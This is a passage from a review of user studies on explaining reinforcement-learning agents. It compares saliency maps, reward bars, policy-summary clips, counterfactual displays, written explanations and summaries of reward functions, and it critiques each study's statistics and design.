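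The reanalysis added up each person's losses over all 14 decisions, so a display that helped people at some decisions and hurt them at others could appear to have no effect. This has happened with another display. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) studied 69 people who predicted moves in a larger version of noughts and crosses. One group could see the agent's five highest-rated options for its previous move. The list helped at three decisions where the game continued in the same direction. At three others, the last move had changed the game, and people who relied on the old list predicted worse. Scoring predictions as right or wrong revealed only one of these six differences.

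### Imagining the next explanation

Participants gave a reason for each prediction, and the researchers sorted the reasons into six kinds. This table shows how often the average participant used each of the four main kinds over the 14 decisions.

| Reason for the prediction | Neither | Saliency maps | Reward bars | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state of the game | 11.6 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
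| The agent's earlier actions | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| An earlier explanation | – | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| What the next explanation would show | – | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The last row was unexpected. Some people predicted the agent's action by first predicting how the display would explain it. One participant chose an object because it would provide the most rewards for both damage and destruction, meaning its bars would be the tallest. People who saw bars did this more than three times as often as people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.00005). In the group with both displays, 91% of the imagined explanations involved only bars, and just two people imagined both.

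Reward bars suit this strategy because they come with a rule for choosing an action. Someone who can guess the bars for each target only has to add them up and pick the highest total. Saliency maps have no such rule, so even someone who imagined the next map perfectly would know which objects mattered but not which one the agent would attack.

The strategy did not clearly improve predictions. The group with only saliency maps rarely used it but was the most accurate at five decisions, and one or the other of the two groups with bars was the most accurate at five. People who had only bars mentioned the current state of the game significantly less than the other groups did. They may have paid less attention to the game map because they spent so much time on the bars, which were in a different part of the screen.

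The size of the difference between the displays is uncertain because people's wording may not show how they reasoned. One participant who saw saliency maps chose a target because it was a small enemy fort with fairly low health. The researchers counted this as a reason based on the game, but size and health each have a saliency map, so the person may have been imagining those maps. An imagined reward bar is easier to recognise because "reward" is a more distinctive word.

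### Whether people need both displays

The 2019 paper concluded that the combination of displays was "needed to achieve a statistically significant improvement" over no explanation. This accurately describes the significance tests, but it does not show that the displays work only together. A significant result for one group and non-significant results for two others do not show that the first group did better than the other two.

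The two sets of invented scores below show why the published results cannot settle the question.

| Possible pattern | Neither | Saliency maps | Reward bars | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each display helps by itself | 50 | 59 | 64 | 73 |
| The displays help mainly in combination | 50 | 50 | 55 | 73 |

In each row, people with both displays score 23 points more than people with neither. People with bars also average 14 points more than people without them, and people with maps average 9 points more than people without them. These differences are close to those in the experiment, so its results fit either row.

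To tell the two patterns apart, researchers need to test whether adding saliency maps helps people who have bars more than people who don't (an interaction). In the top row, maps add 9 points with or without bars, while in the bottom row they add 18 points with bars and none without. Neither paper reports this test or directly compares the group with both displays to the group with only bars.

The experiment was also too small to show much about the effect of each display alone. With about 31 people per group, an improvement of half a standard deviation in scores would fail to reach significance about half the time. The reward bars alone could well have helped without producing a significant difference.

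Another problem is that people with only saliency maps saw one row of them, for the attack the agent chose, while people with both displays saw four. The second group therefore had more than the two single displays combined, and the extra maps may explain part of its higher scores. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this difference. A fair test would need another group with four rows of maps and no bars.

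The groups also differed in background. Two-thirds of those with both displays studied engineering, compared with 39% of those with neither. This probably explains little of the result. Engineers scored higher than others in the group with no display (a correlation of 0.25) but slightly lower in the group with both. A rough calculation suggests that the same share of engineers in both groups would have raised the no-display group's average by about 4 points, well short of the 23-point gap. Another weakness is that the experiment assigned explanations to whole sessions. People in the same session may be alike in other ways, but the analysis treats all 124 participants as independent.

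The sample matters more for whether the results apply to other lay users, since it had a high share of engineers and game players. Without any display, people with gaming experience described the agent better (a correlation of 0.44), but with reward bars this advantage disappeared. Perhaps newcomers learned from the bars what players already knew, in which case the bars would help the general public more than they helped these students. But only 27 participants had no gaming experience, including four who saw both displays, so this is no more than a possibility. People less comfortable with charts might instead find the bars too much work.

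### Later evidence

No published study appears to have repeated the four-way comparison. The closest support for the bars comes from *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), which found that reward bars helped people identify what agents prioritised in a driving game and in Pac-Man. That task requires less interpretation of the bars than describing an agent's whole method, but the result still shows that the benefit is not limited to one tank game and one rubric.

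Whether saliency maps help users depends on what they are asked. In the earlier survey of 31 Oregon State students by Greydanus and colleagues, one of two Breakout agents had learned to rely on extra pixels that hinted at the right move. The agents looked nearly identical on video, and 67.7% of the students thought the one using the hints was following the ball. When they watched again with saliency maps, 67.7% said it was attending to the hints. A map can show directly what an agent attends to, but maps did not help users work out an agent's goal in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues. That experiment did not test saliency maps and reward displays together.

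Koujalgi and colleagues also ran a new experiment on combining displays, without saliency maps or reward bars. They showed 86 people an agent playing a four-in-a-row game, along with none, some or all of three charts showing how the agent rated each square. When answers were scored as right or wrong, no group did significantly better than another at any of four predictions. With partial credit, one group that saw two charts did significantly worse on the first prediction (p = 0.042). Since each group had only about 11 people and the effect appeared in one prediction out of four, this is at most a hint that extra displays can make people's predictions worse.

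The Oregon State team built a new agent rather than trying to replicate its result. Dodge and colleagues wrote that no combination of displays had clearly performed best, and they suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the original agent because it had no model of the game. The new agent planned by predicting future situations, and the team then developed a step-by-step procedure for reviewing its decisions. In a later study, people who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations but no procedure. A larger share of the problems reported by the procedure group were correct.

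## Attention and reward displays added to clips of an agent

Participants in the Oregon State experiment studied 14 decisions that the researchers had picked. Outside an experiment, an agent may make thousands of decisions, and a user has time to look at only a few. A policy summary is a set of short clips that a program selects to show how the agent behaves when its choice matters most. Several teams have added saliency maps, reward bars or other displays to such clips and tested what people learn from them.

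### How a policy summary picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS, a program that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, runs the agent through many games and scores every situation that comes up:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The score is the gap in expected reward between the agent's best and worst available actions. The gap is small for a car on an empty motorway, where its next action matters little, but large when a pedestrian is ahead, because braking and speeding up lead to very different results. The program keeps the situations with the largest gaps and shows each one as a clip, with a few moments before and after. A later version also skips situations that look much like one already in the summary.

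Q-values are the agent's own estimates, so the summary depends on what the agent has learned. If the agent never learned that pedestrians matter, braking and speeding up near one will have similar Q-values, and the summary may leave out the clip a user most needs to see.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, had to change the formula for the Atari version of Pac-Man. Agents there have nine possible actions and ignore some of them, so the lowest Q-value may mean very little. The researchers therefore replaced the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values with the gap between the highest and second-highest. For example, three actions might be worth 80, 78 and 10 in a corridor, and 80, 50 and 45 at a junction. The original formula scores the corridor 70 and the junction 35, but the new one scores them 2 and 30, so the junction ranks higher.

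In two early experiments with a total of 88 participants, people were better at identifying the stronger of two Pac-Man agents when they watched HIGHLIGHTS clips than random clips. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends summaries to teams of agents. Twenty participants did better on questions about how the agents coordinated when they had its summaries than when they had a separate diagram for each agent.

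### Saliency maps over the clips

Clips show what an agent does but not which information it uses, so Huber and colleagues added saliency maps, shown as green highlighting over the video. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One had the game's normal scoring, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

The 133 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS clips, with or without the green overlay. For each agent, they selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones. They also saw three pairs of agents and chose which agent in each pair should play on their behalf. Random guessing would be right half the time.

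| Clips | Average score for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random with overlay | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with overlay | 2.55 | 71% |

Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips had higher object scores than those who saw random clips, both without the overlay (r = 0.34, p = 0.008) and with it (r = 0.58, p = 0.00003). Here r is the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if two groups score alike and 1 if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. Adding the overlay to HIGHLIGHTS clips made almost no difference to scores on either task.

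The overlay may have lowered object scores on random clips. The paper reports no significant improvement (p = 0.965), but the researchers used a one-sided test of whether the overlay helped. In such a test, a p-value so close to 1 means that scores went strongly in the other direction, and a test for harm would have given p ≈ 0.04. However, the same people were somewhat better at choosing the stronger agent (r = 0.21, p = 0.062), so neither result is conclusive.

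The overlay did slightly better when participants described each agent's strategy in their own words. With HIGHLIGHTS clips, it raised the average score from 1.50 to 2.13 (r = 0.20, p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from participants noticing that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man, which a saliency map can show. Noticing this did little to help them tell the agents apart, probably because it was true of all three.

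Most participants did not mention the overlay when they explained their answers, and some complained that it was hard to see in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people misread widely spread highlighting as a sign of a good agent that was considering more information, when the agent had not yet learned what was important. People who knew about machine learning found the maps easier to interpret. In the main study, participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research chose the better agent more often with the overlay than without it, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

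### Reward bars beside the chosen moments

Septon and colleagues, including three members of the same team, replaced the overlay with reward bars. They also recruited from Mechanical Turk and, after screening, had 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. For each pair of reward types, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

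Reward bars improved accuracy in both games, whichever moments the summary showed. In the driving game, each group with bars did better than each group without them (p between 0.014 and 0.018), and the same was true in Pac-Man (p < 0.001). The paper gives no effect sizes. HIGHLIGHTS clips led to higher accuracy than random ones only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), and when people had bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

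Two cases were especially hard. One driving agent earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, so its preference for speed was fairly slight. A Pac-Man agent preferred eating ghosts to eating normal pills, but its reward bars for the two were almost the same height.

| What people saw | Correct about the driving agent | Correct about the Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
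| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

Nobody did better than guessing on the Pac-Man agent. The designers had given ghosts 100 times the weight of normal pills, but the bars show expected reward rather than weights, and a maze contains many pills. A viewer who read the bars correctly could easily conclude that the agent gave equal weight to ghosts and pills.

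The comparison was also slightly uneven because people with bars saw still images, while the other groups saw videos. The images were still because the bars describe a single moment. The bars helped even though people couldn't see the motion, but a still image is also easier to study.

### Whether the question favoured the bars

Septon and colleagues argue that bars worked better than saliency maps because they show values that reflect the agent's preferences. The viewer only has to compare the bars' heights. To learn the same thing from a saliency map, a viewer has to work out why a highlighted object mattered. If a ghost is highlighted, the agent may be hunting it or running away from it, which would suggest opposite priorities.

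But this advantage exists only if the question is about priorities. The researchers suggest that the bars may have been "too suited" to their task. The match was even closer in Pac-Man, where they decided what each agent preferred by watching its Q-values and actions over several full games. The correct answers therefore came partly from the same kind of numbers that the bars display. In the driving game, the answers came from the reward settings, and the evidence for the bars was weaker. The games differ in many other ways, so the source of the answers may not explain the weaker evidence.

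A question about what information an agent uses would favour saliency maps for the same reason. The 2021 participants learned from the overlay that the agents relied on Pac-Man's surroundings, which reward bars could not have shown. The two studies also used different tasks and agents, so the gap between their results does not measure how much better bars are. A fair comparison would put both displays on the same clips and ask both kinds of question. The Oregon State experiment compared the displays directly, but its results for bars alone were inconclusive.

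Still, the bars' success is not trivial, because people may want to know whether a car will put speed before safety, and many could not work out such priorities from video. The finding supports using bars to show an agent's priorities, but it does not establish that bars improve people's understanding of agents in general.

### Showing what would have happened instead

Reward bars show the reward an agent expects, but viewers may find it hard to picture what that means for its driving. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, which shows the agent's real path and the path it would have taken after its second-best action. The program forces that action once and then lets the agent continue normally for seven steps. In the driving game, a red rectangle marks the imaginary car as it moves away from the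 real one.

To choose which moments to show, COViz compares the two end points:

Im(s) = |V(end of real path) − V(end of alternative path)|

V is the total future reward the agent expects from a situation. The original HIGHLIGHTS score was unsuitable here because a car can often undo one bad move. It might change lanes and immediately change back, leaving two nearly identical paths.

In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of display and judged which rewards each of three driving agents prioritized. In the second, 49 people saw every type except plain clips.

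| Display | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clips | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz and bars was significantly better than either display alone in both studies. Effect sizes calculated from the first study's published statistics are large, at about r = 0.51 over bars and r = 0.62 over COViz. COViz and bars did not differ significantly from each other.

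It is less clear that either display is much use by itself. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random guessing, which would be true if people could also answer that an agent had no preference. But their example question offers only two rewards, and guessing between two options would score 50% on average.

The bars-only display showed bars for the action the agent chose, while the combined display also showed them for the alternative action. Some of the combined display's advantage may therefore come from comparing two sets of bars rather than from the video. In the second study, people always saw the combined display last, so practice may also have improved their results, but the first study did not have this problem and gave almost the same result.

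Participants did not like the display that helped them most. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. One found the combination "too confusing". In the first study, participants answered worst with plain clips but gave them the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

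### Changing the picture until the agent changes its mind

Researchers can change the situation to show what would have led the agent to act differently, instead of changing the action to show what follows. Suppose Pac-Man takes a long route to a pill. If he would take the short route with only the ghost removed, the ghost is probably why he took the long one.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, produced such pictures with a type of network that can also turn horses into zebras in photographs. Their version sorts game screens by the action the agent takes, and learns to turn a "go left" screen into a "go right" screen with as few changes as possible. For the three Pac-Man agents in the study, between 46% and 59% of the altered pictures made the agent take the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method.

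After exclusions, 81 participants from Mechanical Turk remained. They saw five still images for each agent, and all but the control group could move a slider to change each image into an altered version. They then picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent and could earn one point per agent.

| Display | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Original images only | 0.80 |
| Older altered images | 1.18 |
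| New altered images | 1.65 |

People shown the new images scored roughly twice as high as the control group (r = 0.48, p = 0.001) and also higher than people shown the older ones (r = 0.28, p = 0.038). Part of this gain could come from the researchers' decision to exclude anyone who never looked at an altered image, a rule that could not apply to the control group. The analysis left out seven of the 30 people shown the new images and none of the 30 controls, so those who remained in the new-image group may have been more attentive.

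Knowing an agent's goals did not help people choose the right agent for a task. They had to say which agent would score more points and which would survive longer, and neither type of altered image improved their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing correctly also requires knowledge of the game. People tend to assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most, but an aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts.

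Both kinds of altered image seem to have left people less satisfied. The control group gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5 after the first task, compared with 3.20 for the older images (r = 0.41, p = 0.004). For the new images, the researchers tested only whether satisfaction was higher than in the control group, and got p = 0.996, which suggests that it was lower. Some participants complained about glitches in the images.

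The 2023 paper also compares displays across studies, reporting that people achieved 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps in the 2021 study, 50% with the new altered images and 60% with reward bars in the study by Septon and colleagues. These percentages are a poor way to rank the displays because the tasks were so different. Guessing among three answers gives an average score of 33%, while guessing which objects are right from a list of six would usually give a much lower one.

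### Explanations in sentences

A written explanation can give viewers a reason they would have to work out for themselves from a chart. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an extra model for each source of reward alongside the agent. Each model learns how strongly its source, such as a goal or a dangerous object, affects every part of the map. When a user asks why the agent did not go another way, the program compares these influences along the two routes and fills in a sentence. For example, the user might read that going down leads past dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

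The study's 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. In the first round, the researchers made sure everyone was wrong, and then most participants saw an explanation. The baselines were a pair of raw Q-values, such as 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down, and a heatmap of the reward the agent expected from each square. Unlike a saliency map, this heatmap showed how good a place was, not how much it influenced the decision. The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

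| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Sentence about influences | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Raw Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap of expected reward | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was significant, so the study does not show that sentences are better than Q-values or heatmaps. Participants did rate the sentences easier to understand, at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for Q-values and 3.00 for heatmaps. When explaining their predictions, 71% of participants given sentences drew on the kind of information they had been shown, compared with 28% of those given Q-values and 21% of those given heatmaps.

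The task suited the sentences very well, because predicting the next route required knowing which coloured shape was dangerous, and the sentences included that information. A Q-value of 9.85 for one route doesn't help people predict the route on the next map.

### Pictures of the world an agent expected

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used pictures to explain an agent's failures. Their agent had a world model, which predicts the result of an action. The researchers trained a second model to work backwards from a result to the situation that should have come before it. If a user wanted the agent to do something else, this model could generate a picture of the world in which the agent would have done it.

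Seventy people watched an agent fail to make coffee in four fictional kitchens where the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then chose an object and a description of what had happened to it, and had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly.

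With the extra pictures, 65% of answers were correct, compared with 27% without them. The odds of a correct answer were 5.12 times as high. People also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower workload. They spent about the same time on each kitchen (3.55 minutes with the pictures and 3.68 without). Unlike the altered Pac-Man images, these pictures improved both performance and satisfaction.

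The task was probably easier than understanding an agent's strategy. The researchers had deliberately trained the agents in kitchens that never changed, so the generated picture in effect showed the kitchen as it should have been, and participants could look for the difference. When the missing object was not essential to the recipe, only 27% found the cause with the pictures, and 3% without. The overall statistics also treat each person's four answers as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. Singh and colleagues hope that users could use such pictures to change an agent's surroundings and so its behaviour, but they did not test this.

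### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can write more varied explanations than a program that fills in sentence templates, but they can also make things up. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this by first training a decision tree to imitate the agent. For each action, they gave the language model the tree's sequence of rules, such as whether a room was unexplored or contained rubble, and asked it to explain the action.

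In a search-and-rescue game, 29 people predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high with rule-based explanations as with none, and 14.2 times as high as with explanations a language model wrote from examples of the agent's behaviour. If 20% of predictions were correct with the language model's explanations, for example, odds 14.2 times as high would mean about 78% were correct with the rule-based ones.

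These two ratios suggest that the explanations based on examples were worse than no explanation. The language model tended to treat any agent in a rescue game as one that would clear rubble as soon as possible, even if this one was exploring first. People who believed such an explanation would expect the wrong move. The rule-based explanations did about as well as those written by a human expert, and much better than the same rules written out by a template (an odds ratio of 18.1).

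Participants also marked anything in an explanation that seemed false or illogical. Invented content had no significant effect on their prediction accuracy, perhaps because many invented details were irrelevant to the next move. An explanation without invented details could still give the wrong strategy, which would harm predictions more.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between what participants marked and what the model had made up, and they conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented content. But the estimate is very imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.6, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 10, so people may have been quite good at spotting inventions or no good at all.

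There is better evidence that people judge explanations too generously. When participants compared explanations side by side, they did not significantly prefer rule-based explanations to example-based ones, even though the example-based ones had led to far worse predictions. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit what the agent was doing but liked it anyway because it could have been true of a different agent.

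## Showing a reward function in full, in part or in summary

Clips, reward bars and written explanations mostly show what an agent did or expected in particular situations. A designer can also show people the reward function, which defines the agent's goal. A short list is enough for a function with three features, but few people will read all of a list of thirty, so the designer has to decide what to leave out.

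### One goal shown in four ways

In their 2021 plan for testing reward explanations, Sanneman and Shah describe four ways to explain a reward function. The designer can list every feature and weight, list only some of them, group the features into broader concepts, or demonstrate the behaviour the function produces.

Take an invented robot that carries medicine around a hospital and loses points for six things.

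| Form | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|
| Full list | Passing too close to a patient −10, passing too close to a member of staff −8, bumping into furniture −4, scraping a wall −3, each minute taken −2, each 1% of battery used −1 |
| Partial list | Passing too close to a patient −10, passing too close to a member of staff −8 |
| Grouped concepts | Crowding people −9, damaging the building −3.5, using time and energy −1.5 |
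| Demonstration | A video of the robot squeezing past a patient to make a delivery |

Each number in the grouped version is the average of two weights from the full list.

Suppose the robot can take a short corridor, where it would pass one patient too closely, or a longer route that crowds nobody. The corridor takes 2 minutes and 1% of the battery, so the robot would lose 10 + 4 + 1 = 15 points. The longer route takes 8 minutes and 4% of the battery, so it would lose 16 + 4 = 20 points. The robot therefore takes the corridor.

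Someone with the full list can work out which route the robot will take. Someone with the partial list would expect the long route, because it avoids both losses they know about. The grouped version gives the right answer (13.5 points against 18), but it doesn't show whether the robot loses more points for crowding a patient or a nurse.

The video shows which corridor the robot chose but not why, since a robot that ignored patients altogether would take the same one. AI systems that learn goals by observation have the same problem. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) notes that several reward functions can fit the same observations and that acting on the wrong one can be risky.

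### Which form people understood best

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations for reward functions with different numbers of features. They measured workload and how well people understood the rewards. When the reward functions had more features, workload was higher and understanding was poorer.

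Direct information about the reward function worked well regardless of the number of features, but showing people all or nearly all of the function was associated with a higher workload. Grouped concepts supported understanding better than any other method except direct information. When the function had many features, grouped concepts were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

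The best way to show a reward function depends on how much attention the viewer can spare. An engineer who has to approve a hospital robot can reasonably study all six weights in its reward function, while a nurse who meets the robot in a corridor probably needs the weights summarized in three groups. Demonstrations seem less suitable for either viewer, perhaps because viewers have to work out the weights themselves.

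In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Sanneman examined two further sources of difficulty: the number of tasks a person does while receiving the explanation and the number of agents sharing the work. Together, the thesis experiments again suggested that direct and complete information increases workload. Grouping was a promising compromise, but the groups had to suit the setting and the user. In the hospital example, grouping patients with staff would work for a porter but not for someone checking how the robot treats patients.

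People also gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents. Sanneman suggests that many agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated plans. This suggestion is based on people's ratings rather than a test of what they understood.

### Letting a program choose the groups

Making groups by hand, as in the 2022 experiments, takes time and depends on the designer's judgement. Sanneman and colleagues (2023) automated the grouping with the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what helps predict a chosen quantity. Earlier research had found that languages divide up colours almost as efficiently as possible by this standard. "Crimson" is more specific than "red", but a language with many such specific words is harder to use.

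The program looks for the groups that maximise

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

Here X is the detailed description of a situation, such as which square of a grid the agent is on, Y is the reward in that situation, and Z is the group the program assigns the situation to. I(Y;Z) is the *informativeness* of the grouping, or how much you learn about the reward from knowing the group. I(X;Z) is its *complexity*, or how much detail about the situation the group preserves. Both are in bits, and one bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities. The number β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity.

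For example, suppose a grid has only four squares, two worth +1 and two worth −1, and β is 0.5.

| Grouping | Complexity | Informativeness | Objective | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate squares | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups, good squares and bad squares | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two groups, each with one good and one bad square | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.5 | 1 |
| One group | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |

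The program picks the second row. Showing all four squares separately takes an extra bit and gives no more information about the reward. A higher β makes the program merge more groups, and if β is above 1 it always puts everything in one group, which gives the viewer no information.

The last column gives the *reward distortion*, the average squared error when someone who knows only the group makes the best possible guess at the reward. In the third row the best guess is 0, which is always wrong by 1. To judge their explanations, the researchers preferred distortion to informativeness because it accounts for the size of an error. Mistaking a reward of 1 for 0.9 is much less serious than mistaking it for −1.

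### Testing the groups on people

Sanneman and colleagues tested the explanations in two settings. The first was a grid of 25 squares with rewards between −1 and +1. In one version, the "Manhattan" grid, a single square was worth +1 and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, so neighbouring squares had similar values. In the other version, every square had a random reward.

The second setting used a chart of 122 colours. A colour's reward was either the amount of blue in it or a scrambled version of this, in which two almost identical blues could have very different rewards.

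In both settings, participants saw a heatmap showing rewards rather than influence, with one to eight regions, each labelled with its value. They then ranked the squares or colours by importance, planned the best route across a grid, and completed the NASA Task Load Index.

Good groupings become less distorted as they become more complex, so the effects of distortion and complexity are hard to separate. The researchers therefore also had the program group squares by irrelevant features. Grouping by column, for example, produced vertical strips that could be as complex as the good groupings but gave much less information about the reward.

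Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 completed the colour survey, and the analysis included 45 from each. Each person saw two of the explanations. The table shows how closely the results correlated with the properties of the explanations. A value of 1 means the two had the same rank order, −1 means the order was reversed, and 0 means there was no relationship.

| Relationship | Random grid | Manhattan grid | Blue value | Scrambled blue value |
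|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and route planning | −0.68 | −0.63 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) | 0.24 (p = 0.06) | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

When the researchers analysed each version separately, only the random grid showed a significant link between complexity and workload. After they combined the two versions of each setting and allowed for differences between people, the link was significant in both settings. In the grids, the fitted workload score was about 80 for a map with a single region and rose by about 34 for each bit of complexity. Doubling the number of equally large regions adds one bit, so a map with four such regions would score about 147. In the colour task, the fitted score started at about 156 and rose by about 39 per bit.

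Sanneman and colleagues fitted straight lines, but they point out in the 2024 version of the paper that the true relationship may be curved. Simplifying an explanation beyond some point could make it harder to interpret and raise the workload again.

The very strong correlations between distortion and feature ranking are weaker evidence of comprehension than they seem. The researchers compared people's rankings with the true rewards rather than the rewards shown on the map, so someone who read a distorted map perfectly would still get a low score. The correlations show that people learned more about the reward from less distorted maps, which is what a designer needs to know, but they don't show whether mistakes came from the reader or the map.

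A strong correlation also doesn't mean that people did well, since even for a map with no distortion, the fitted line for the grids predicts a feature-ranking score of only 0.35 out of 1. The word "importance" may partly explain the low scores. In the study's sample answer, squares worth −1 tie for first place with squares worth +1, because both have a large effect on the total. Anyone who took "important" to mean "valuable" would have put the −1 squares last. Participants saw examples of correct answers beforehand, so it is unclear how many made this mistake. Under this scoring, someone could also rank every square correctly without knowing which ones the agent should avoid.

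### Why route planning failed with colours

In the grids, people planned better routes with less distorted maps, but there was no significant relationship in the colour task. Sanneman and colleagues suggest two main reasons.

Some people chose the best route by luck, even when they saw completely uninformative colour maps. Participants had to take a shortest path of nine squares, which left few routes to choose from. A five-by-five grid, for instance, has only 70 such paths between opposite corners, and many of them share most of their squares. When guesses can score well, a better explanation can't raise scores as much.

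The other reason is the layout. In the grid task, the heatmap covered the same squares that people had to cross, so they could plan a route by following the high values. In the colour task, the heatmap covered a colour chart, and the route ran through a separate grid of coloured samples. People had to find each sample's colour on the chart, look up its reward, and remember it while comparing routes. The 2024 version adds that similar colours may have been hard to tell apart.

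The study can't show how much each reason contributed, but the second reason suggests that designers should put reward information directly on the scene where the agent acts, so that people can use it without translating it first.

### Correcting a robot after learning what it is unsure about

Understanding a reward function is useful if it helps people fix errors in it. A robot that learns from demonstrations may learn the wrong goal, and Sanneman and Shah (2021) argued that people could teach it more efficiently if they could see the gaps in what it had learned. Merker, Walker and Bobu tested a version of this idea in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), using a real robot arm that carried a mug across a table.

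The robot arm's four goals were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid a laptop and avoid people. The method finds gaps by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If someone always holds the mug upright but passes the laptop at varying distances, the demonstrations don't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. The method labels such a feature underspecified and asks about it.

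Twelve people with moderate experience of robots each taught the arm in three ways. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first showed its current best path. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on that. The researchers had chosen which feature the robot would be uncertain about, so it always named the right one. They then trained a reward function on a fixed set of earlier demonstrations plus the person's new ones, and checked how good the resulting paths were.

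| Before the demonstration | Change in reward | Workload | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot's own path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001) and was the only method that improved the reward on average. The improvement was small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best paths available. Workload and preference did not differ significantly.

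Most of the advantage seems to come from how the program used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the program gave more weight to what the demonstration showed about that feature, on the assumption that the person was concentrating on it. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the reward worse (−0.017). When the researchers applied the weighting to all three methods, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), although naming the feature still did slightly better. The experiment therefore supports the whole procedure, but gives little evidence that the explanation alone led people to make better corrections.

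People understood which feature the robot was indicating. After hearing the feature's name, they overwhelmingly reported emphasising it, and they became less consistent about the other three goals. When they only watched the robot's path, they often misidentified the problem.

But knowing the feature wasn't enough for people to know what to do about it. Some people who heard that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop kept the arm as far away as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than they had with the other methods. The average distance hardly changed, but the spread between people was 0.137, compared with 0.062 after a simple request and 0.109 after watching the robot's path. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

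Some participants who preferred watching the robot's path said it gave them something concrete to fix. One participant who preferred the request alone found that knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to correct it. Showing both the path and the feature's name might suit more people, but the study didn't test this.

The researchers told participants all four goals and repeated them before each method, so participants only had to learn what was missing from the robot's version. The task is harder for someone who must first work out what the robot values and then decide whether those values are wrong.

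### Rewards without named features

All of these studies used goals that someone could put into words or draw on a map, but many learned reward functions can't be described that way. A neural network that scores a language model's answers, for example, may compute each score from thousands of internal values, none of which corresponds to a concept such as honesty or politeness. Sanneman and Shah acknowledged that showing a reward function directly may not be feasible when people can't interpret its features.

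This removes the option that worked best in 2022. A list of weights, whether full or partial, is useless if its entries have no meaning. Asking people for corrections also becomes difficult. The robot arm could use the word "laptop" only because the researchers had given it a list of named features.

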